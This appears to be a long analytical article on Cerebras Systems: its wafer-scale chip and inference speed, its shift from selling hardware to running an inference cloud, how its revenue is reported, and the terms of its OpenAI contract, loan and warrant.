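# Cerebras's shift from selling AI systems to running an inference cloud

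## Cerebras, its chip and the steps from selling machines to hosting them

Cerebras Systems is a computer company based in Sunnyvale, California, that designs very large processors for artificial intelligence. Five engineers who had worked together at an earlier server company, SeaMicro, founded it in 2015 and incorporated it in April 2016. One of them, Andrew Feldman, is its chief executive. For most of its history, Cerebras earned money by building and selling machines. Since August 2024 it has also kept some machines, installed them in rented data centers and charged customers to run AI models on them. By the time its shares began trading on Nasdaq on May 14, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had agreed to buy more than $20 billion of this hosted computing.

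Cerebras made this change partly because of its chip, which is unusually good at one stage of running an AI model and needs a lot of expensive hardware to do it.

### How a model writes an answer

AI developers distinguish training from inference. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference means using the finished model to answer a request. A developer trains a model once or a few times, then runs inference for every customer request.

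A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and sellers usually price inference by the token. Each request goes through two stages. In the first, prefill, the processor reads the prompt. Because all of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, the processor can work on thousands of them in parallel and use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. In the second stage, decode, the model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For each token, the processor fetches the weights again (all of them, in the simplest kind of model) and does a small calculation with each.

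So decode consists mostly of fetching data. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a confidential draft from June of that year, Cerebras said this leaves the cores of graphics processors (GPUs), the mostly Nvidia chips that run most of the world's AI, waiting for data. On interactive inference, it said, they "often run at less than 5% utilization". That figure comes from a competitor and applies to GPUs serving people who want quick replies. An operator can raise utilization by batching, since one reading of the weights can yield a token for each of many users. Batching makes each token cheaper, but it doesn't make any one user's answer arrive sooner.

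For a single user, the ceiling on decode speed comes from memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its memory:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

### A chip with its memory on board

A GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. These chips hold a lot of data, but all of it has to pass through the connection to the processor. This worked well for graphics, the job GPUs were originally for, because a picture breaks up into many independent pieces, and the cores can work on some while data for the others is on its way. During decode, the cores have no such independent work to do while they wait. SRAM, a faster kind of memory, can sit on the processor itself, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. But it costs more and takes up more space per bit, and an ordinary chip has room for very little of it.

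Cerebras makes one enormous chip from each silicon wafer. A chip factory normally prints dozens of copies of a chip on a wafer and then cuts them apart, but Cerebras has its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, leave them joined as one processor. The regions that a factory prints on a wafer are electrically separate, so Cerebras had to devise wiring to connect them. It also had to deal with the flaws found in every wafer. A maker of small chips can throw out the bad ones, but Cerebras can't discard part of a wafer-sized chip, so it added spare circuit blocks and a way to route around defective blocks.

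The third version, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 or WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimeters, compared with about 840 for the largest earlier chips. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its share-sale document dated May 11, 2026, lists 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which the cores can read at 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second. Each WSE-3 sits in a machine called the CS-3, which powers and cools it. Cerebras introduced a successor, the CS-4, in August 2026, after the listing.

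Cerebras put the WSE-3's bandwidth at 2,625 times that of Nvidia's B200, a package that holds two chips. That implies 8 terabytes per second for the B200. The multiple shrinks as Nvidia's chips improve. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary*, part of its first public filing in September 2024, put the same WSE-3's bandwidth at 7,000 times that of the leading GPU then on sale.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. One B200 package has enough memory beside it to hold all the weights, and reading them once at 8,000 gigabytes per second takes 17.5 milliseconds. One user can therefore get at most 8,000 ÷ 140, or about 57, tokens per second. At that rate, an answer of 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a model that reasons at length before it replies, takes almost three minutes.

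The same model takes up 140 gigabytes and a wafer holds 44, so it needs at least four wafers, and more if the operator wants ample room for the working data that builds up during long conversations. Cerebras splits a model of this size between its layers, so the first wafer does the first part of the work on a token and sends its result to the second, and so on. The memory ceiling, calculated as before, is 21,000,000 ÷ 140, or 150,000 tokens per second.

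Actual speeds are far below that. In January 2025 Cerebras advertised 1,600 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That is one token every 625 microseconds, and reading the weights takes only about 7 of those if each weight is two bytes. Arithmetic doesn't account for the rest. In the 2024 summary Cerebras rated 2,048 CS-3s at 256 exaflops, or 125 petaflops (125 million billion operations per second) each. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, which would take one machine about one microsecond at its full rated speed, though real programs don't reach that speed.

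Most of the rest is probably coordination. A model of this kind has around 80 layers, and each has to finish before the next can begin. Results have to move from core to core across the wafer, then by cable to the next machine. The operator may also be giving up some speed for each user to serve more of them. Whatever the exact shares, memory is no longer the main limit on the wafer, so more memory bandwidth alone would do little to speed up responses.

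The figure of 57 for the B200 is also inexact, and Nvidia's systems can exceed it. An operator can spread the model over eight packages that read in parallel, store each weight in one byte or half a byte, or use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. In May 2025 an independent benchmarking firm tested Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token. Cerebras delivered just over 2,500 tokens per second to each user, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to which the B200 belongs, delivered about 1,000. Cerebras was therefore about two and a half times as fast on that model, although its chip has more than two thousand times the bandwidth of a B200.

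Cerebras usually claims to be "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU-based systems on leading open-source models. In the small print of a press release, Cerebras (2026) says the improvement may vary with the workload, configuration, date and model. The advantage is also mainly in decode. In the May 2026 amendment, Cerebras says its wafer would be the fastest at both prefill and decode, but is much better at decode in relative terms. It plans systems in which other companies' chips do the prefill.

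Buying this speed means buying many machines. The model that fits in one B200 package takes four CS-3s, at a reported price of up to $3 million each. A model with a trillion weights (Cerebras has advertised a service for one, Kimi K2.6) would take 46 wafers at two bytes per weight, or 12 at half a byte. Training doesn't require so many, because the system can bring the weights in from outside, use each one on a large batch of data and then remove it from the wafer. That is why Cerebras could tell investors in 2024 that a single wafer was enough for even the largest models.

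The wafers also have to stay busy. They work in sequence, so one user's token occupies only one of the four at any moment, and the other three sit idle unless they are processing other users' tokens. To justify the purchase, an owner needs heavy traffic on the same model for most of the day, which few companies have. Many more would like the speed for one product, or for a few hours at a time, and a host can serve them together on the same machines. This seems to be the plainest business reason for Cerebras to run a cloud, though it doesn't apply to national laboratories, the US Defense Department and governments building their own AI, which want the hardware and the data on their own premises.

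Hosting also shifts risk to Cerebras. A company that sells a machine gets paid even if the customer leaves it idle. Cerebras tells investors that as a host it has to build systems for its own use, lease data centers with enough power and cooling for them, and divert resources from making units "that could otherwise be sold to customers". If there is too little traffic, Cerebras is left with idle machines and the leases.

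### From the first systems to the stock listing

Cerebras recorded its first revenue in 2019, delivered its first systems in 2020 and followed them with a second generation in 2022. In their letter at the front of the May 2026 amendment, the founders call this period "The Wrong Time". They write that they had built something extraordinary, "but the market wasn't ready". By their account, a few customers in supercomputing and the life sciences saw its value, but nearly everyone else considered AI unproven and was not yet limited by GPUs, and the machines "struggled to find a home". They credit ChatGPT with the change and write that by early 2025, when models had become useful enough for people to use them everywhere, "inference usage exploded".

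In 2022 Cerebras got most of its revenue from hardware, which brought in $15.6 million of the $24.6 million total. It spent $155.4 million on research and development that year.

Cerebras's sales took off before it had an inference service to sell. In July 2023 G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, agreed to pay around $100 million for the first of as many as nine supercomputers, called Condor Galaxy. A month later Cerebras, a G42 subsidiary and an Abu Dhabi university launched Jais, a language model, so at least part of this early demand was for training. Revenue in the first half of 2024 was $136.4 million, up from $8.7 million a year earlier, and $104.3 million of it came from hardware. SiliconANGLE (2024), citing the New York Times, reported that G42 accounted for 87% of the total.

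The chip's suitability for decode wasn't new either. The WSE-2, on sale from 2021, already had 40 gigabytes of on-chip memory and a bandwidth of 20 petabytes per second, close to the figures for the WSE-3. So Cerebras had the right kind of hardware for about three years before it offered inference as a service. The founders' explanation is that they had a good machine before there was a market for it. This is surely partly true, since hardly anyone was paying for faster chatbot answers before late 2022. But ChatGPT had been out for well over a year and a half when the service opened. In their letter, which they wrote to help sell shares, the founders don't mention how long Cerebras itself took to turn from training to inference.

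The shift is visible in drafts of Cerebras's 2024 registration statement, the Form S-1 that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the American public. The form includes the prospectus, which is the offering document. In the confidential draft of June 17, Cerebras wrote that its inference cloud "will be available" and that it expected the service to be ten times faster than GPU services. The cloud opened in August. In the third draft, dated August 29, Cerebras (2024) wrote that the service "is also available" and that it delivered the tenfold speed advantage on leading open-source models.

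The public version followed a month later, on September 30. In it Cerebras listed selling supercomputers first among its business models, followed by general cloud computing, some of it on Condor Galaxy machines that G42 owned, and then the inference cloud. The company estimated the 2024 market at $72 billion for training hardware and $43 billion for inference, and expected training to remain slightly larger in 2027. It divided its revenue into hardware and "services and other", and did not show how much came from hosting. Its growth plans did include inference, under the note "We recently launched our inference solution". The filing was mostly about selling machines, and SiliconANGLE's summary fairly described the new cloud as "another potential source of revenue growth".

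The filing then stalled for a year while Cerebras built up the business it had only outlined there. In February 2025 the French developer Mistral began using Cerebras hardware for its chatbot, Le Chat, and the search company Perplexity did the same for its Sonar model. In March Cerebras announced six new data centers, in Dallas, Minneapolis, Oklahoma City, Montreal, New York and France, which together were expected to raise its inference capacity twentyfold, to more than 40 million tokens per second. In April Meta agreed to use Cerebras for the service that offered its Llama models to programmers. Fourteen months after the March announcement, however, Cerebras told investors that it used data centers in the United States and Canada and was still "in the process of expanding to other countries".

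Cerebras withdrew its S-1 on October 3, 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reports that the withdrawal came days after the company had raised $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and after Feldman had said the money would not affect the plan to go public. The outdated prospectus may largely explain the decision. Cerebras had not updated it since September 2024, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). Its accounts ended in June 2024, before the inference service existed, so investors relying on it would have had an outdated picture of the business. With $1.1 billion of new money, Cerebras could also afford to start again.

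The new filing included a much bigger customer, OpenAI. Cerebras signed a contract with OpenAI on December 24, 2025 for 750 megawatts of inference computing, and began delivering capacity on January 23, 2026. In February OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a model for writing software in real time that runs on Cerebras machines. In March Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, signed a term sheet to put Cerebras systems in its own data centers. Cerebras announced its second public S-1 on April 17, followed by an amendment on May 11 and the final prospectus on May 13. The offering was priced at $185 a share, and trading began on May 14.

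Cerebras had changed how it described itself in those nineteen months. The 2024 summary begins with "Cerebras is an AI company" and adds, "We design processors for AI training and inference." The summary in the May 2026 amendment opens with "We are building the fastest AI infrastructure in the world", and the founders count Cerebras among the first semiconductor companies to have a cloud business. Its market forecasts had also changed. Drawing on Bloomberg Intelligence, Cerebras now expected the part of the inference market open to it to grow by 45% a year through 2029, and spending on training infrastructure by 20%.

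Cerebras is more cautious in the same document's risk factors, where it says that "our revenue historically has been derived from sales of our hardware systems" and that it is "only in the early stages of monetizing" its cloud. It wrote this after 2025, when its total revenue reached $510.0 million.

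## What counts as cloud revenue, and how far the business had shifted

Cerebras reports its revenue in two lines, hardware and "cloud and other services". The second line made up $151.6 million of the $510.0 million total for 2025. It includes support, software and consulting as well as Cerebras Cloud, the hosted service, and a good part of it comes from customers who own their Cerebras machines. *OpenAI's side chip* (2026), an update on the company from the research firm Sacra, mistakenly attributes the whole $151.6 million to Cerebras Cloud.

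### The ways Cerebras sells computing

A customer that wants full control of its data and equipment buys CS-3s and installs them on its own premises. Cerebras counts the price as hardware revenue when control of the machines passes to the customer, usually on shipment or delivery, though under some contracts the machines must first meet agreed acceptance terms. It can therefore record the hardware revenue from even a very large installation in a single quarter. Each machine also comes with a renewable software subscription. Such support agreements run for one to five years, and Cerebras spreads their revenue evenly over the term, in the cloud and other services line.

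Some customers who own a cluster in their own data center pay Cerebras to manage and operate it. Cerebras also recognizes this fee as revenue over time and reports it under cloud and other services.

A single sale can produce both hardware revenue and cloud and other services revenue. When a contract combines several products, Cerebras divides the price among them and recognizes each part by its own rule. Suppose a hypothetical customer signs a $100 million contract, with $80 million for machines and $20 million for five years of software and operation. Cerebras would record $80 million of hardware revenue on delivery and $1 million of cloud and other services revenue every quarter for five years, even though it hosted nothing for the customer.

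Cerebras sells hosted computing mainly in two forms. A customer with steady traffic can reserve dedicated capacity, a fixed amount of computing for a fixed term. These contracts are generally take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the capacity even if it goes unused, and Cerebras recognizes the revenue over the term as it provides the service. A customer with less predictable traffic can buy on demand, either paying for tokens as it uses them or buying a bundle in advance. On-demand customers can also rent computing for a training run of an agreed length. Cerebras tells investors that many customers began on demand and moved to dedicated capacity as their workloads grew.

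Customers can also buy the service through other companies' storefronts, including AWS Marketplace, Microsoft Marketplace, Hugging Face and OpenRouter, where they pay by use. Cerebras counts these sales as cloud revenue too. When a customer prepays for a bundle of tokens, Cerebras receives the cash upfront but records the revenue as the customer uses the tokens.

The rest of the revenue line comes from professional work, such as preparing a customer's data, designing a model or building a custom one. Depending on the contract, Cerebras recognizes revenue from custom models either as it does the work or all at once when the customer accepts the result.

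The two revenue lines also don't separate training from inference. Customers use the machines they buy for both, and they can rent hosted machines for both. Some train a model on their own hardware and then serve it to the public from Cerebras's cloud. A rise in cloud and other services revenue alone is therefore weak evidence that Cerebras has become an inference company.

### Two cases that strain the labels

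Cerebras's cloud revenue includes the fee it earns for operating a cluster in a customer's building. The customer has paid for the machines and supplies the building and the electricity, so Cerebras takes on none of the risks of hosting. A measure of how far Cerebras has become a host should therefore exclude this fee. The fee also grows when Cerebras sells more machines, so a surge in system sales can look, a little later, like growth in hosting.

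By contrast, some of the revenue from OpenAI's contract could end up in the hardware line, even though its 750 megawatts are the largest piece of Cerebras's planned cloud business. OpenAI has some choice over how Cerebras delivers the capacity, and Cerebras warns that the mix of its two revenue lines may vary from period to period depending on what OpenAI chooses. If Cerebras hosts a block of capacity, it will recognize the revenue over a term of three or four years, or up to five if OpenAI extends the term. If OpenAI instead took machines for its own site, most of the revenue would presumably count as hardware revenue on delivery.

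The same computing, for the same customer, could thus appear as cloud revenue spread over time or as hardware revenue concentrated in one quarter. A fall in the cloud share could reflect a decision by OpenAI to own some of the machines rather than weaker demand for fast inference.

### The mix at the time of the filing

Cerebras's non-hardware revenue was already substantial before it had an inference cloud. In 2022 it made up about 37% of total revenue, a higher share than in 2025, although the sum was only $9 million. In the first half of 2024, the last six months before the inference service opened, it was $32.1 million. Some of that may have been from hosted computing for training, which Cerebras already offered.

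In 2024, hardware brought in $212.0 million and cloud and other services $78.3 million, or 27.0% of the total. In 2025, hardware brought in $358.4 million and cloud and other services $151.6 million, or 29.7%. Some press reports put the cloud line's growth in 2025 at 99%, but the figures in the May 2026 amendment work out to 94%. The line's share of revenue rose only slightly because hardware grew by 69% from a much larger base, supplying two-thirds of the $219.7 million that Cerebras added to its revenue. Cerebras attributes the rise in hardware mainly to demand from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.

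In explaining the cloud line, Cerebras first credits greater services and support revenue from the "larger installed base of on-premises systems" that it had sold to G42 and MBZUAI. It then cites growing demand for cloud inference in the second half of the year. It gives no dollar amount for either.

The half-year figures put a rough limit on the second cause. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras (2026) reports $62.9 million for the cloud line in the first half of 2025, which leaves $88.7 million for the second half, about $26 million more. Unless support revenue fell, which seems unlikely with more machines in the field, inference can't have added more than that between the two halves, or about 5% of the year's revenue. This limit applies only to the acceleration that the amendment describes, not to all inference revenue, because Cerebras already had some in the first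 half.

When Cerebras filed to go public, its shift to cloud showed mostly in its signed contracts and its spending. It signed the OpenAI contract, its largest cloud deal, at the very end of 2025 and delivered no capacity under it that year. The direct cost of the cloud line had already risen by 252% in 2025, compared with the 94% rise in revenue, as Cerebras added systems and computing capacity for inference. In the amendment, it told investors to expect cloud and other services to make up a "significantly higher percentage" of revenue because of OpenAI.

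### The 2026 quarters

The shift happened quickly. The table gives reported revenue in millions of dollars. The cloud figure for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from the growth rate Cerebras later reported, and the fourth-quarter figures are the annual totals minus the first three quarters.

| Quarter | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Cloud line's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 2025 | 69.7 | 29.8 | 30% |
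| Q2 2025 | 70.3 | 33.0 | 32% |
| Q3 2025 | 96.8 | 38.9 | 29% |
| Q4 2025 | 121.7 | 49.8 | 29% |
| Q1 2026 | 110.6 | 82.8 | 43% |
| Q2 2026 | 54.1 | 126.0 | 70% |
| Q3 2026 | 68.9 | 141.9 | 67% |

Cloud's share of revenue hardly changed during 2025. Cloud revenue grew in every quarter, but hardware revenue grew at least as fast in the second half. The share rose markedly in the first quarter of 2026, for which Cerebras (2026) reported 178% more cloud revenue than a year earlier. The first deliveries to OpenAI took place that quarter and probably account for much of the increase. Hardware revenue also rose, by 59%, and was still larger than cloud revenue. Cloud revenue overtook it in the second quarter, when Cerebras listed its shares.

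In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew another 13% over the second quarter but fell slightly as a share of total revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's filing, reports that cloud revenue grew 265% over the year while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. It describes this as a move from one-time hardware sales toward recurring cloud contracts.

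The part about cloud contracts is right. Accounting explains part of the overall drop in hardware and all of the second-quarter drop.

### Core revenue

Since the listing, Cerebras has published an adjusted measure beside the revenue it calculates under standard US accounting rules. It calls this core revenue and defines it as follows:

core revenue = reported revenue − pass-through revenue + amortization of customer warrants

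Pass-through revenue is money that a customer pays Cerebras to cover data center costs incurred on that customer's behalf. Cerebras has also given some customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares for almost nothing. Accounting rules require Cerebras to deduct the value of these warrants from its revenue gradually, a process called amortization, and core revenue adds the deductions back. Neither adjustment applied in 2025, so core revenue and reported revenue are identical for that year.

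Cerebras reconciles them for the second quarter of 2026 like this, in millions of dollars:

| | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported revenue | 54.1 | 126.0 | 180.1 |
| Less pass-through revenue | 0 | −14.5 | −14.5 |
| Plus amortization of customer warrants | +28.0 | +16.2 | +44.3 |
| Core revenue | 82.1 | 127.7 | 209.9 |

The two adjustments nearly cancel out for cloud revenue, but nothing offsets the warrants in hardware, where they reduced revenue by a third. Reported hardware revenue was 23% lower than in the second quarter of 2025, but core hardware revenue was 17% higher. Cloud made up 61% of core revenue, compared with 70% of reported revenue.

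Reported and core revenue were nearly equal in the first quarter, at $193.4 million and $191.3 million, because Cerebras deducted only $2.1 million for warrants and received $4.1 million in pass-through revenue. From the first quarter to the second, reported revenue fell by 7% while core revenue rose by 10%.

Reported revenue, which deducts the value of the warrants, seems the better guide to what a sale was worth to Cerebras's owners. The warrants work much like a discount, because the right to buy shares for a cent or less is valuable to the customer and comes at existing shareholders' expense. Cerebras adds the deduction back, arguing that it is not a cash cost, depends on the valuation of its shares, and has nothing to do with prices or volumes. The customer does pay the full invoiced amount in cash.

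Core revenue is a better measure of the mix between machines and cloud because it shows what Cerebras billed for each, excluding reimbursed costs. The warrant deduction can sharply reduce one business's reported revenue in a single quarter, even if the amount of computing it sold hasn't changed.

The two measures have already caused confusion. Analysts expected third-quarter revenue of $214.7 million. 24/7 Wall St. compared this with reported revenue of $210.8 million and called it a narrow miss. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, compared it with core revenue of $230.9 million and found that Cerebras had comfortably beaten it. Wheatley's comparison is almost certainly the right one, because Cerebras's August guidance covered only core revenue, and the analysts' figure falls within the guided range of $214 million to $216 million.

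### How much of the shift is real

Core hardware revenue in the third quarter was $86.0 million, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business news service. That leaves $144.9 million of the $230.9 million in core revenue, or 63%, for the cloud line. Core hardware revenue fell 11% from a year earlier, a smaller drop than the 29% in the reported figures.

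Hardware sales vary a lot from quarter to quarter because a few large deliveries can determine the total, so comparing longer periods is more reliable. In the first nine months of 2026, core hardware revenue was about $280 million, up 18% from $237 million in the same months of 2025, while reported hardware revenue fell by only about 1%. The mix changed because reported cloud revenue more than tripled, from roughly $102 million to $351 million, while the hardware business stayed roughly the same size.

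The releases for the first two quarters don't separate hosting from support, but two assumptions give a rough minimum for hosting revenue in the third. The first is that the cloud line's entire $49.8 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 came from support and other services, which is certainly too high because Cerebras was already selling inference. The second is that support revenue grows in proportion to the number of machines customers own. Cerebras recorded about $570 million of hardware revenue in 2024 and 2025 together, so the further $280 million in 2026 would raise support revenue by about half, to some $74 million a quarter. That would leave about $70 million of the third quarter's $144.9 million in core cloud revenue as hosting.

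On these assumptions, hosted computing made up just under half of the line by then, and the true share is probably well above that because the assumptions overstate support. The estimate could be too high if Cerebras had sharply raised its support prices or sold a lot of consulting, but there is no sign of either in its announcements, which report many new cloud customers and data centers. In 2025, by contrast, Cerebras mentioned support for G42 and MBZUAI first when explaining the line's growth.

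The shift has still been a little slower than some expected. In June, *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* (Kansal, 2026) reported stock analysts' estimates. By the end of September, the cloud line had supplied 56% of the year's core revenue. Cerebras expects core revenue of $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter, and the cloud line would have to supply about 88% of that quarter's total to reach two-thirds for the year. If its share stays at 63%, it will finish the year at about 58%. The reported figures would be somewhat higher because of the warrants, and a large delivery of hosted capacity to OpenAI could change the result on either measure.

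Cerebras still presents hardware as a continuing part of its business. In *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a report on the third-quarter results in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, Feldman describes three channels: selling systems directly, running Cerebras's own cloud, and supplying other companies' clouds. On that day's call with analysts, Wheatley reports, Feldman saw an opening "particularly on the hardware side", because buyers of GPUs face long waits and higher prices. Core hardware revenue for the quarter was a third higher than the $64.6 million analysts had expected.

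## The OpenAI contract: what was bought and on what terms

Most of the hosted computing Cerebras has contracted to supply is for OpenAI. Their contract, the Master Relationship Agreement of December 24, 2025, combines a large purchase of computing with a loan to Cerebras and a warrant on Cerebras's shares.

The two companies announced the deal in January 2026 without giving a price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) puts its value at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. In their letter in the May amendment, the founders of Cerebras put it at more than $20 billion. The contract probably didn't double between January and May, because Cerebras's accounts for the end of 2025, a week after the signing, already show $24.6 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Other customers are unlikely to account for much of that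 sum, since Cerebras's total revenue that year was only $510 million.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

In its final prospectus, Cerebras (2026) says OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of inference computing, which Cerebras expects to deliver in blocks, or tranches, from 2026 through 2028. Each tranche has its own term of three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to a total of five. A three-year tranche that began in January 2026 would end in January 2029, and a four-year tranche delivered at the end of 2028 would run to the end of 2032.

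OpenAI pays fees as Cerebras delivers the tranches. The commitment is take-or-pay, but only for tranches in service, so OpenAI owes no fee for a tranche that Cerebras never delivers.

OpenAI also reimburses Cerebras for certain data center costs, mainly fitting out the buildings, rent, security, power and other utilities. This partly protects Cerebras if electricity or rent costs more than it expected.

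OpenAI has an option to buy a further 1.25 gigawatts, for delivery in tranches by the end of 2030. Exercising it in full would raise the total from 0.75 to 2 gigawatts.

The agreement also includes joint engineering. The founders write that the companies will "co-design future models for future Cerebras hardware". OpenAI could make its models run faster on the same machines by choosing their size and structure to suit the wafers, and Cerebras would learn early what OpenAI's next models need. A model designed for wafers would presumably run less well on other chips, which would give OpenAI a reason, but not an obligation, to extend its tranches.

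### Why the contract is in megawatts

Large computing deals are now commonly measured in megawatts, a rate of electricity use, because power limits how many machines a data center can run. Cerebras cites a global power shortage and calls power the largest contributor to operating expenses in AI computing. OpenAI's contract reserves megawatts, the part of the service that is hardest to find at short notice.

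The unit also allows the hardware to change. Cerebras will deliver tranches until 2028 and has already introduced a successor to the CS-3. If OpenAI had ordered a fixed number of CS-3s, the last ones delivered might have been outdated.

Suppose Cerebras's next machine generates twice as many tokens with the same power. At a fixed fee per megawatt, OpenAI would get all of that improvement. Cerebras would benefit only if the new machines cost it less per megawatt or it could charge more for them.

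The 750-megawatt figure doesn't show how many tokens OpenAI will receive. It is also a poor basis for comparing this contract with OpenAI's purchases of GPU computing, because chips differ in how many tokens they produce from the same power and how fast they produce them.

### What Cerebras must do

Unless the companies agree otherwise, Cerebras must deliver the tranches by set dates and spread them across a specified number of data centers. Each campus must provide a minimum amount of capacity, and the sites must meet physical and cybersecurity requirements. Cerebras warns that these conditions limit its choice of locations and landlords and could raise its costs.

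OpenAI can terminate part or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses the delivery dates or falls far enough short of the agreed service levels, which set how reliably the computing has to run. Cerebras may also owe credits, refunds or damages.

Cerebras may still be liable to OpenAI if a landlord fails to deliver. If a building opened six months late, for example, Cerebras could owe OpenAI a larger penalty than it collected from the landlord, while earning nothing from the delayed capacity.

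OpenAI might not want to terminate over a modest delay, since it would lose fast computing it couldn't easily replace. But the right to terminate would still give it leverage to ask for a lower price or better terms in return for accepting new dates.

The agreement also contains exclusivity provisions that restrict Cerebras from supporting, collaborating with or selling certain products and services to certain named competitors of OpenAI. Cerebras doesn't name these competitors in its risk factors, but it warns there that such restrictions may cause it to lose business with "major technology companies that are leading participants in the AI industry". OpenAI can still buy computing from Cerebras's competitors, and Cerebras lists as a risk that OpenAI may buy more from them.

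It is hard to judge how much business Cerebras loses because of the exclusivity. The restriction covers only certain products and companies. Cerebras still signed its term sheet with Amazon Web Services three months after the OpenAI agreement, and Wheatley reports a deal with Microsoft in November 2026. Such a clause would more likely cover a rival developer of AI models than a company that mainly rents out computing. The few developers that buy inference on OpenAI's scale are also the customers that could do most to reduce Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI, so even a short list of restricted companies could be costly.

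### The loan

In January 2026 OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion at 6% annual interest to speed up its engineering, manufacturing and data center expansion. Cerebras is due to repay the loan in equal installments over three years, starting after it delivers the last tranche of the first 250 megawatts, and must finish by December 31, 2032. It can repay early without a penalty.

Cerebras can repay in cash, or by delivering computing, hardware or other services. OpenAI waives the interest on non-cash repayments. If Cerebras repaid $600 million in computing and $400 million in cash, it would owe interest only on the $400 million.

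If Cerebras repays the whole loan in computing, the loan will have worked like an interest-free advance payment. Cerebras would supply about $1.0 billion of computing late in the contract for cash it received, and probably spent, near the beginning.

The terms are much harsher if the relationship fails. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a material breach that OpenAI fails to correct, Cerebras may have to repay the outstanding balance immediately, with interest. OpenAI can also take control of the account holding the loan money and direct the bank to stop following Cerebras's instructions. Certain other events have the same consequences.

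Cerebras could therefore face a demand for up to $1.0 billion just as it lost its largest source of expected revenue. It could probably pay, since its share offering raised about $5.4 billion after costs, but replacing OpenAI as a customer would be much harder.

### The warrant

Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 33,445,026 non-voting shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. The shares vest in the steps below, and OpenAI can buy only those that have vested. The last column values the shares at the $185 offer price, in millions of dollars.

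| Condition for vesting | Shares | Value at $185 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cerebras receives the loan, as it did in January 2026 | 4,459,337 | 825 |
| Cerebras's market value passes $40 billion or OpenAI makes certain fee payments, whichever comes first | 5,574,171 | 1,031 |
| Committed delivery dates for tranches of computing | 23,411,518 | 4,331 |
| Total | 33,445,026 | 6,187 |

The $40 billion test uses an average share price over 30 days. Right after the offering, Cerebras had about 219 million shares outstanding, including non-voting shares, worth $40.5 billion at the offer price of $185. Passing the test therefore required little more than holding that price.

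The delivery dates include those for the optional 1.25 gigawatts, so the warrant vests in full only if OpenAI buys all 2 gigawatts. If it did and exercised the whole warrant, it would own about 13% of Cerebras, based on the number of shares at the offering. The warrant expires on December 24, 2035, or earlier if OpenAI no longer has any purchase commitments or payments due.

### A rough price

Dividing the founders' figure by the committed capacity gives a price for each megawatt over its whole term:

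$20 billion ÷ 750 megawatts ≈ $26.7 million per megawatt

That is about $8.9 million per megawatt-year if every tranche runs for three years, and $6.7 million if every tranche runs for four, or about $760 to $1,015 per megawatt-hour. American factories usually pay less than $100 for a megawatt-hour of electricity, so electricity can account for only a small part of the price. The rest must cover the machines, buildings, staff and any profit.

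The actual price is probably higher, because the founders say "more than" $20 billion. If all $24.6 billion of contracted revenue came from OpenAI, the price would be $8.2 million to $10.9 million per megawatt-year. That overstates the fee itself, because the total includes revenue from other customers and some reimbursed costs. The founders' $20 billion figure may also include some reimbursed costs.

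These prices leave out the warrant, which makes the computing cheaper for OpenAI. At $185 a share, the full warrant is worth about $6.2 billion. OpenAI has to buy 2 gigawatts to get all the shares, which would cost about $53 billion at the same price per megawatt, so the warrant would be worth about 12% of the cost. Comparing the full warrant with $20 billion gives 31%, which exaggerates the discount because $20 billion buys less than 2 gigawatts.

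The discount on the committed 750 megawatts depends on how the delivery shares vest. If they vest in proportion to the megawatts delivered, OpenAI would receive 8.8 million of them for the committed capacity, in addition to the 10.0 million shares tied to the loan and to Cerebras's market value. Together, the shares would be worth about $3.5 billion, or 17% of the price. OpenAI's net cost would be between $5.5 million and $7.3 million per megawatt-year.

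On the same assumption, OpenAI would receive another 14.6 million shares for buying the optional capacity. They would be worth $2.7 billion at the offer price, equivalent to a discount of about 8% on some $33 billion of computing. If Cerebras's share price doubled, so would the discount. The option therefore becomes more attractive to OpenAI as the shares rise, unless Cerebras can charge more for the additional computing.

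The $6.2 billion figure is based on the offer price. OpenAI's actual gain will depend on the share price when it sells, and existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution. At the $89.02 a share that investors paid in Cerebras's last private funding round, in early 2026, the full warrant would have been worth about $3.0 billion. The deductions from Cerebras's reported revenue use the warrant's value when Cerebras granted it in December 2025, not its value at the offer price.

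### The backlog and its timetable

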